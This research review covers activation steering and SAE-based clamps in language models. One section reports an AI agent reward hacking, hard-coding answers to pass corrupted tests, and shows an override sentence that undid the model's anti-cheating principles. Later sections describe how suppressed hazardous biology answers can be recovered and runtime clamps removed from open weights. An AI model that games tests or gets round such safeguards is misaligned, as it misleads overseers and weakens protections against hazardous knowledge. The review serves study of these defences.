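Some of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to noise, because Raj counted a setting as passing only if even the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval was within the limit. But some settings that passed on the protected benchmarks still damaged other abilities. Raj didn't test floors, which could do better. Still, if the researchers chose an edit because it kept four benchmark scores steady, those scores are weaker evidence that the edit is harmless.

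### Stopping a model from cheating on tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meek and colleagues studied it with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with corrupted tests. A correct program fails these tests, so a model can pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. They ran Qwen3.5-27B as an agent that could write and run code over up to 120 turns.

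They steered the model at one layer, on every token of its reasoning, along three kinds of direction.

- The hacking direction points from passages in which the model declined to cheat towards passages in which it cheated or planned to. The researchers averaged activations over each kind of passage, after subtracting the average for the rest of the same run. They capped this direction or subtracted from it.
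- They trained another direction by gradient descent to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and the model's own cheating sentences less likely. They trained one version for capping and a separate one for addition.
- The document direction comes from runs in which the model had a written set of principles against reward hacking. It points towards reasoning that cites the document. Here they used a floor or addition, because ordinary reasoning doesn't cite the document and the edit has to supply something missing.

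The researchers tested each setting with 60 runs, two on each of 30 problems, including ten on which the model had cheated before. They also ran the model on the original versions of the problems, which had correct tests, to see whether steering made it worse at programming. The table shows most of the settings.

| Edit | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
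| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained direction, cap at −4 | 3% | 83% | 70% |
| Trained direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
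| Trained direction, add 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Trained direction, add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Document direction, floor at 5 | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Document direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Document direction, add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Document in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Caps and subtraction are nearly indistinguishable on the hacking direction. Both can eliminate cheating in 60 runs. Averaged over every strength tested, the model solved about 75% of the original problems under caps and 72% under subtraction. With 60 runs, the 90% confidence interval around a solve rate of 75% is 65% to 83%, so a 3-point gap is little evidence of a real difference.

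With the trained directions, addition looks better than caps, with an average solve rate of 77% compared to 66%. The difference may reflect the directions more than the edits, since each version came from its own training run with a random starting point.

The floors did worst. Even the highest one left cheating at 10%, while adding 8 along the same direction cut it to 3% with almost the same solve rate. A floor doesn't change projections that are already above the limit, and the text that leads to cheating may sometimes have projections above it.

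The table also lists runs on the corrupted problems that ended with neither a cheat nor an honest submission, a side effect that the cheating and solve rates don't measure. These made up 13% of runs without steering. With the trained direction, they rose to an average of 21% under caps and fell to 8% under addition. A cap at −12 stopped all the cheating, but a quarter of the runs ended without an honest submission.

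Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs the model's activations less than uniform addition. They measured the average change per token relative to the natural spread of activations, counting tokens that a cap leaves unchanged as zero. Even if capping is the smaller edit, it brought no measurable gain in programming ability, though a solve rate over 60 runs may be too crude to detect one.

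A cap also stops being selective if it is so low that nearly every natural projection exceeds it. It then sets nearly all of them to τ, which makes it a whole-unit ablation.

The researchers then tried the steering methods on prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of tasks in ordinary language. They used 91 prompts to choose new strengths and limits, and 309 to test them. They also retrained the directions to favour sentences that only refuse to cheat and don't mention submitting code. A judge model also counted degenerate answers.

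| Edit | Cheated | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Retrained direction, cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Retrained direction, cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Retrained direction, add 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Retrained direction, add 28 | 6% | 11% |
| Document direction, floor at 40 | 30% | 7% |
| Document direction, add 24 | 27% | 3% |

Adding 24 along the retrained direction led to less cheating than the cap at −25 and slightly fewer degenerate answers. Adding along the document direction also led to less cheating and fewer degenerate answers than the floor. The confidence intervals overlap, so these advantages are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if caps and floors had fewer side effects. The mildest cap did keep degenerate answers at 3%, but it left more of the cheating in place.

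On the programming tasks, putting the document in the prompt worked about as well as steering. Adding a sentence that told the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests undid most of the document's benefit. Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be harder to override with a prompt, but they didn't test that sentence on a steered model.

A fairer comparison would also include adding the vector at fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, adding a vector at a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic text in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering fewer tokens raised perplexity and repetition less. Some of a cap's benefit may therefore come from editing fewer tokens.

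### Steering only inside a band

Haider and colleagues combined steering with the activation bands they had used to remove concepts. Ordinary steering changes every coordinate of the hidden state by a fixed amount. In their restricted version, the concept's band determines where the change applies. They tested both methods on Llama-3.2-3B, steering it away from one AG News category at a time, with steering vectors built from the last token of each text.

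| Category steered away from | Rise in perplexity, ordinary | Rise in perplexity, restricted | Fall in accuracy on other categories, ordinary | Fall in accuracy on other categories, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Sport | 5.7 | 1.8 | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| Business | 2.2 | 0.9 | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| Science and technology | 4.7 | 1.3 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

Ordinary steering and the restricted version both removed nearly all of the target category, lowering accuracy on it by at least 90 points. Restricting the edit cut the rise in perplexity by more than half in every category. It halved the damage to the other categories when the target was sport, but increased it for business and for science and technology. The average damage was about the same, at 24 points for ordinary steering and 26 for the restricted version.

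Masking a band produced the same pattern, probably again because bands measured on news prompts cover a larger share of the values from other news stories than of those from running text.

Choosing a different steering vector limited the rise in perplexity about as much as adding a band did. In another comparison, Haider and colleagues built the vector from average representations instead of the last token's and steered without any restriction, and perplexity rose by only 0.9 to 1.4. The table compares this with zeroing the band.

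| Target category | Fall on the target, steering | Fall on the target, band masking | Fall on other categories, steering | Fall on other categories, band masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.3 points | 95.0 points | 15.6 points | 18.8 points |
| Sport | 98.3 | 97.5 | 1.1 | 33.8 |
| Business | 100 | 91.2 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Science and technology | 98.3 | 88.7 | 3.3 | 39.2 |

For sport and science and technology, plain addition removed the target with almost no harm to the other categories, while band masking lowered their scores by more than 30 points. Addition failed completely on world news, where it harmed the other categories more than the target. It also raised perplexity somewhat more than masking throughout, with masking raising it by 0.6 to 0.7. Still, the sport and science results make it hard to argue that an edit needs an activation range to be selective.

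A third comparison in the same paper looks far more favourable to bands, but deserves caution. Its baseline is directional ablation, which sets the projection onto one direction to zero on every token. Ablation raised perplexity by 900 to 1,070 and reduced accuracy on the other categories almost to zero. It also lowered the MMLU score from about 0.53 to about 0.32, which is close to guessing.

Removing a direction that distinguishes one kind of news story from another shouldn't wreck a language model. The direction may have overlapped with a large component that all text shares, like the massive activations that some models can't work without. If so, the baseline did badly because it also removed some of that component, and outperforming it isn't evidence for editing only a range of activations.

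### Limits that don't carry over

A limit is only useful if ordinary text falls on the correct side of it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether this holds outside English for the floor that Lu and colleagues used in Qwen 3 32B. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, they translated role-play instructions and questions into 30 languages and recorded the model's average activation in each when it answered as itself. They projected these averages onto the English Assistant Axis in the same eight layers and compared them with the English floor.

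Only English had an average projection above the floor. In the other 30 languages, the floor would raise the projection of a typical harmless reply. Languages with a smaller share of the web tended to fall further below the floor (the rank correlation between web share and projection was 0.83), so the floor would change the model most in languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

Yoo and colleagues measured projections but didn't run the floor in other languages, so its effect on the replies there is unknown. It might help, since steering towards the Assistant end by addition reduced clear assistance with harmful requests from 51% to 23% of replies, averaged over nine languages. But a floor is attractive mainly because it leaves normal replies alone, and this one would probably alter them in 30 of 31 languages.

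The direction transferred to other languages better than the limit did. When the researchers extracted a separate axis for each language, its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two independent runs in English. Yet the English axis steered the model nearly as well as each language's own. Pushing away from the Assistant end along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than pushing along the English one. At the strongest push towards the Assistant end, both axes reduced harm by similar amounts.

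Some of the differences between languages may come from the method. A language model did the translations and nobody checked them, and another model judged the replies in every language. Noise in the extraction is unlikely to explain all the differences, because two independent runs in Swahili agreed with each other at 0.89, far better than either agreed with English. The default replies in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were also farther from the Assistant end in languages with a smaller share of the web, but the comparison with the limit covers only Qwen.

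Separate limits for each language would be an obvious fix, but setting them requires role-played responses in that language. Qwen fully played the role in only 38% of its responses in the languages with the least text online, compared with 82% in those with the most.

Limits may also need to change between tasks in the same language. Meek and colleagues found that projections were distributed differently on ordinary-language tasks than on programming tasks, and raised their floor on the document direction from a maximum of 16.5 to 40. They also had to increase the amount they added, from 8 or 16 to 24 or 32. Without these adjustments, the two edits fail differently. Suppose that every projection is 20 higher on a new task. Adding 8 still moves each token's projection by 8, though that may be too weak. A floor of 16.5 now acts only on tokens whose projection would have been below −3.5 on the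 old task. If the projections are 20 lower instead, the same floor may raise the projection of every token.

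## Can range-restricted edits remove a capability from a model?

Edits restricted to part of an activation range can stop a model from answering questions on a dangerous subject, sometimes with less damage to its other abilities than changing its weights. They don't remove the knowledge. The weights stay the same, so the protection lasts only while the edit is running.

### Suppression, erasure and removal

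Researchers call most of this work "unlearning", but the word covers several different outcomes.

- Output suppression: the model stops giving certain answers, for instance by replying "I don't know". It may still have everything it needs to produce them.
- Concept erasure in a classifier: the model stops assigning a label, as when masking a band stopped Llama from answering "sport".
- Removal: the knowledge or skill is gone. Rewording a question doesn't bring it back, and teaching the subject again takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never knew it.

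Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the strictest definition in *Position*. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of an exact set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They class edits made while a model runs as external filters.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test for erasure. Under this test, knowledge is concealed if a prompt can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased otherwise, even if a little further training restores some of it. Some fine-tuning methods count as erasure under this definition. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods on the lowest of its three levels, behavioural suppression, so the same method can count as erasure in one scheme and suppression in the other.

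If a model stops predicting a label after an edit, that is weak evidence that the edit removed the capability. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and could restore the "forgotten" information at high rates for most of them. These methods had changed the final decision but left the relevant features intact in the middle layers.

### Clamping a feature below zero

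In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in two small Gemma models by editing SAE features.

1. They ran the model on text about the unwanted subject and on ordinary text, and recorded how often each feature was active.
2. They discarded features that were active too often on ordinary text, for example on more than 1% of tokens.
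3. They ranked the remaining features by how often they were active on the unwanted subject and kept the top 10, 20 or 50.
4. While the model ran, they set each chosen feature to a fixed negative value, −c, whenever it was active.

In the notation for partial-range edits, R is everything above a threshold θ (here zero) and f(h) = −c.

For a feature with activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, clamping to zero is the same as zeroing the whole feature. With c = 20, the clamp changes the values to 0, 0, 0, 0 and −20, while setting the feature to −20 on every token would also change the four tokens where it was off. Restricting the range therefore matters only when the new value isn't zero. Clamping to −20 moves the last activation by 25, five times as far as zeroing does, so a smaller edit can't explain its effect.

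One feature in Gemma 2B shows why Farrell and colleagues set activations below zero. The feature was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and its maximum activation was 10.88 on the hazardous-biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

| Feature set to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the correct answer, A, keeps a probability above 0.99 |
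| −5 | very little |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |

Loss on ordinary text stayed very low up to this point, and accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall at any value down to −30. But the model became confident in a wrong answer, whereas it might have become uncertain if it had lost the knowledge. The clamp also failed on 5 of the 24 possible orders of the four answer options.

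Setting a feature to a negative value can suppress an answer that setting it to zero would not, because other parts of the network usually support that answer too. Suppose the feature adds 2 points to the right answer's score, the rest of the network adds 6, and the best wrong answer has 5. Zeroing the feature leaves the right answer ahead, 6 to 5. Changing the feature's contribution to −2 puts the right answer behind, 4 to 5, even though the rest of the network still adds 6 points to its score.

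This also explains why zeroing can work when researchers edit many features at once. Haider and colleagues lowered accuracy on a label by zeroing dozens of SAE features. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, damped 50 to 500 features without going below zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, with an SAE of about 4,000 features, this raised the loss on facts about chosen fictional authors 3 times as much as on facts about other authors. With about 64,000 features, it raised the loss 6 times as much. In GPT-2 Small, the larger SAE gave no benefit. Because these figures are ratios, even a weak edit can look precise. Zeroing several features also isn't always enough. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), an unwanted behaviour still occurred at a rate of 88% after four features were clamped to zero.

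Setting a feature to a large negative value may also work by disrupting the model, since SAE features never take negative values naturally. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the same trigger but set a random feature to the negative value. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed far fewer answers and damaged ordinary text more, so the choice of direction mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The chosen features may have mattered there mainly for detecting when to intervene, and almost any large change would have spoiled the answer.

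Such edits can push an image generator's activations outside their normal range. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested four systems that multiply features by a negative number. At the median setting, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the original distribution.

### Clamps compared with changed weights

The usual baseline is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model's weights so that activations on hazardous text move in a random direction while activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. Most comparisons use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fall in this score shows that a capability has been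 suppressed, not that particular training data has been removed.

In Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues could lower accuracy on the biology questions about as much as RMU did. Their clamps lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but seemed to raise the loss on web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the methods for editing them would have to improve before clamping could compete with fine-tuning.

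*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) changes the condition that triggers the clamp. One version, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly above zero so that tiny activations don't trigger it. Its best setting clamped five features to −300. The other version, Refusal Clamp, checks ten features, and if any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, associated with refusing requests, to −500.

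| Gemma 2 2B | Hazardous biology | Four general subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both clamps suppressed hazardous biology knowledge slightly more than RMU did, but they also reduced performance more elsewhere. When Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results into one score, the three methods roughly tie, with Refusal Clamp at 0.82, RMU at 0.81 and Clamp Prime at 0.80. They chose the features to clamp by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology, but trained RMU with only Wikipedia text as an example of what to keep. They acknowledge that this difference may favor the clamps on subjects close to biology.

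They didn't measure fluency, which matters especially for Refusal Clamp. It sets a refusal feature to a large negative value, which ought to make the model refuse less. On the one question they examined in an adversarial test, both the edited model and the RMU model produced gibberish. Refusal Clamp may therefore be scrambling the model's processing rather than making it decline to answer.

### Clamping only when enough of a text is suspicious

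An SAE feature for viruses can be active on a single word in a harmless sentence. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore look at the whole text before deciding whether to edit it. They select features that are much more active on unwanted text than on text to keep, and then compute

ρ = share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active

If ρ is above a threshold τ, the method sets every selected feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The method usually sets τ at the 95th percentile of ρ on text where the model's behavior should be preserved, so about 5% of such text would trigger the edit.

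The range condition here applies to a count over the whole text rather than to one feature's activation. Within a flagged text, the clamp applies whether or not a feature is active, so this isn't strictly a partial-range edit of each unit.

The next table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The researchers kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, so the original model scores 100% on both question sets. For each method, they chose the setting that gave the strongest suppression while keeping at least 99% of general accuracy. They measured fluency with MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies in conversation.

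| Method | Hazardous biology | General questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Clamping token by token | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| Clamping flagged texts | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

This is a better comparison than most because every method had the same limit on side effects. Testing the whole text brought accuracy on hazardous biology questions close to guessing, while RMU left half of the answers intact. The gain in MT-Bench score probably isn't a real improvement in fluency, but there is no sign of damage.

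The percentages can't be compared with those from Khoriaty and colleagues, who scored all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly by luck. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against ranking methods across benchmarks that use different denominators.

A separate experiment by Muhamed and colleagues shows that most of the gain comes from deciding when to edit. When they edited the same features without first testing the whole text, strong clamps still suppressed the hazardous answers, but accuracy on general questions fell, whereas it stayed above 99% with the test.

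### Missed cases and false alarms

Any threshold involves a tradeoff between missing hazardous text and damaging harmless text, especially harmless text on related subjects. Suppose ρ is normally distributed for each kind of text, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a mean of 50% for hazardous biology, 30% for harmless biology and 10% for everything else.

| Threshold | Hazardous texts missed | Harmless biology edited | Other texts edited |
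|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |
| 26.4% | 0.9% | 64% | 5% |
| 40% | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 46.4% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A developer who checks only ordinary text and allows 5% false alarms would set the threshold at 26.4%. This catches nearly all hazardous texts, but it also edits about two thirds of harmless biology texts. Allowing 5% false alarms on harmless biology instead raises the threshold to 46.4%, which misses more than a third of hazardous texts.

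The share of edits that fall on harmless texts also depends on how rare hazardous texts are. Suppose 10,000 texts include 10 hazardous ones and 200 on harmless biology. With a threshold of 26.4%, the edit applies to all or nearly all of the 10 hazardous texts and to about 620 harmless ones. With a threshold of 40%, it applies to only about 45 harmless texts but misses one or two hazardous ones.

Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold for hazardous biology on Wikipedia text, as in the 26.4% row. They tested general knowledge with questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the test would have missed most damage to ordinary biology. Their method lost accuracy only on human ageing, the subject closest to biology, and the loss was about two questions. With thresholds above the 95th percentile, the method let more hazardous questions through, and with thresholds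 below the 90th, it did more harm to general knowledge.

Their other experiments are more reassuring about nearby subjects. They trained a model on the Harry Potter books and tried to suppress what it had learned from them while preserving material from a fan encyclopedia about the same books. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia material rose from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU hardly changed either score. However, the clamp reduced word-for-word reproduction of the books by only 45%. Here the text to keep was itself the nearby subject, so it influenced the choice of both the features and the threshold.

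SAE features often have readable labels, so false alarms are sometimes predictable. The ten features that trigger Refusal Clamp include ones labelled as mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic and as health and safety rules in public spaces, so a question about pandemic counselling could plausibly trigger the edit.

### Detectors and better features in 2026

Newer methods focus more on detection. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on SAE features, with inputs that include how often each feature has been active and its highest activation so far. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know"; otherwise the original model runs unchanged.

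If the replacement never leaks anything, the average leak is provably at most the miss rate times the worst possible leak. Similarly, the average damage to harmless text is at most the false-alarm rate times the worst possible damage, so all errors come from the detector.

Range-restricted edits to two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0%, and general accuracy by 0.5 and 1.4 points. Weight-based methods left hazardous accuracy between 25% and 33%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, and these models started only a little above that, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. The edited systems scored 0% because they declined to answer, which doesn't show that the models know less.

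The same study includes a test closer to the strict definition of unlearning. It compares an edited model with one that never saw the facts in question and reports a p-value, which is higher when the two are harder to tell apart. The detector scored 0.01%, compared with 1.4% to 3.7% for the weight-based methods. All of these scores are low, but the detector's was the lowest even though it suppressed the facts more than the other methods did.

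Li and colleagues traced several false alarms to features unrelated to cybersecurity. These features responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity examples used to train the detector.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations instead of replacing its answer. In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while general accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

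Other researchers have tried to improve the features. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to narrow targets, such as the facts about one person. An SAE learns to reproduce activations, so training rewards it most for capturing large, common patterns. In a Qwen model, the three largest patterns in background text had 329 times the energy (roughly, squared size) of the three largest patterns left in the target text after the background patterns were removed.

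The SCALPEL method adds a training objective that gives similar features to rewordings of the same facts and different features to other text. On average, each fictional author's five most selective features were 24.5 times as active on that author as on background text, compared with 1.9 times for a standard SAE. While the model runs, SCALPEL multiplies each selected feature's contribution by an adjustable strength and subtracts the result wherever the feature is active. A strength of 1 is equivalent to zeroing the feature, and a higher strength pushes it below zero. Across three small models and a set of fictional authors, SCALPEL gave a much better trade-off than a standard SAE and was competitive with RMU, but not clearly better than it.

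### How long the protection lasts

These runtime edits don't change the model's weights. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the model and suggest that clamping could still be useful where people can reach the model only through a company's servers. Khoriaty and colleagues say their method requires the weights to stay private, since anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp. If a model is openly released, a runtime clamp offers almost no protection against someone who wants to remove it.

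Keeping the clamp on doesn't make the suppression complete either. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that with full access to a model's internals, they could recover 90 of 91 suppressed answers to hazardous biology questions while the clamp was active. The model therefore still had the information, though ordinary users don't have that access. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that making a model's final output insensitive to a fact doesn't limit how much its hidden states reveal about it.

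Tests with rephrased questions and further training have given better results, but they also assume that the edit stays in place. Li and colleagues reworded the questions, sampled up to 64 answers to each, and separately trained the models further. Accuracy on the hazardous questions never rose above 0.25%. This shows that the detector still recognised the subject, but the models may still have had the knowledge.

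Muhamed and colleagues trained several versions of a model further on the hazardous questions. The RMU model recovered quickly and eventually outperformed the original model after the same training, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a capability is removed. The original model with their clamp improved gradually, while a model with both RMU and the clamp stayed near chance throughout. When the clamp was kept on during the extra training, accuracy also stayed near chance for about six passes through the data before it began to recover, but the model lost some general knowledge.

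Training can also turn a temporary edit into a lasting one. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuning the model with the same four features clamped to zero reduced the unwanted behaviour from 88% to 0%, with only modest damage to its programming ability. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model so that selected SAE features become less active on hazardous text, while its hidden states on harmless text from the same field stay close to the original. The fine-tuned model then needs no clamp. *CRISP* also tests the model directly on ordinary biology, and uses a language model to rate its fluency from 0 to 2 on the hazardous subject and related ones.

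| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

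CRISP suppressed hazardous biology knowledge about as well as RMU and did much less harm to ordinary biology knowledge, though fluency still fell noticeably in Llama. Its advantage was smaller on cybersecurity. These results suggest that SAE features can help identify what to change in the weights, but the main comparison doesn't include a runtime clamp. Ashuach and colleagues don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, and they leave testing its resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.
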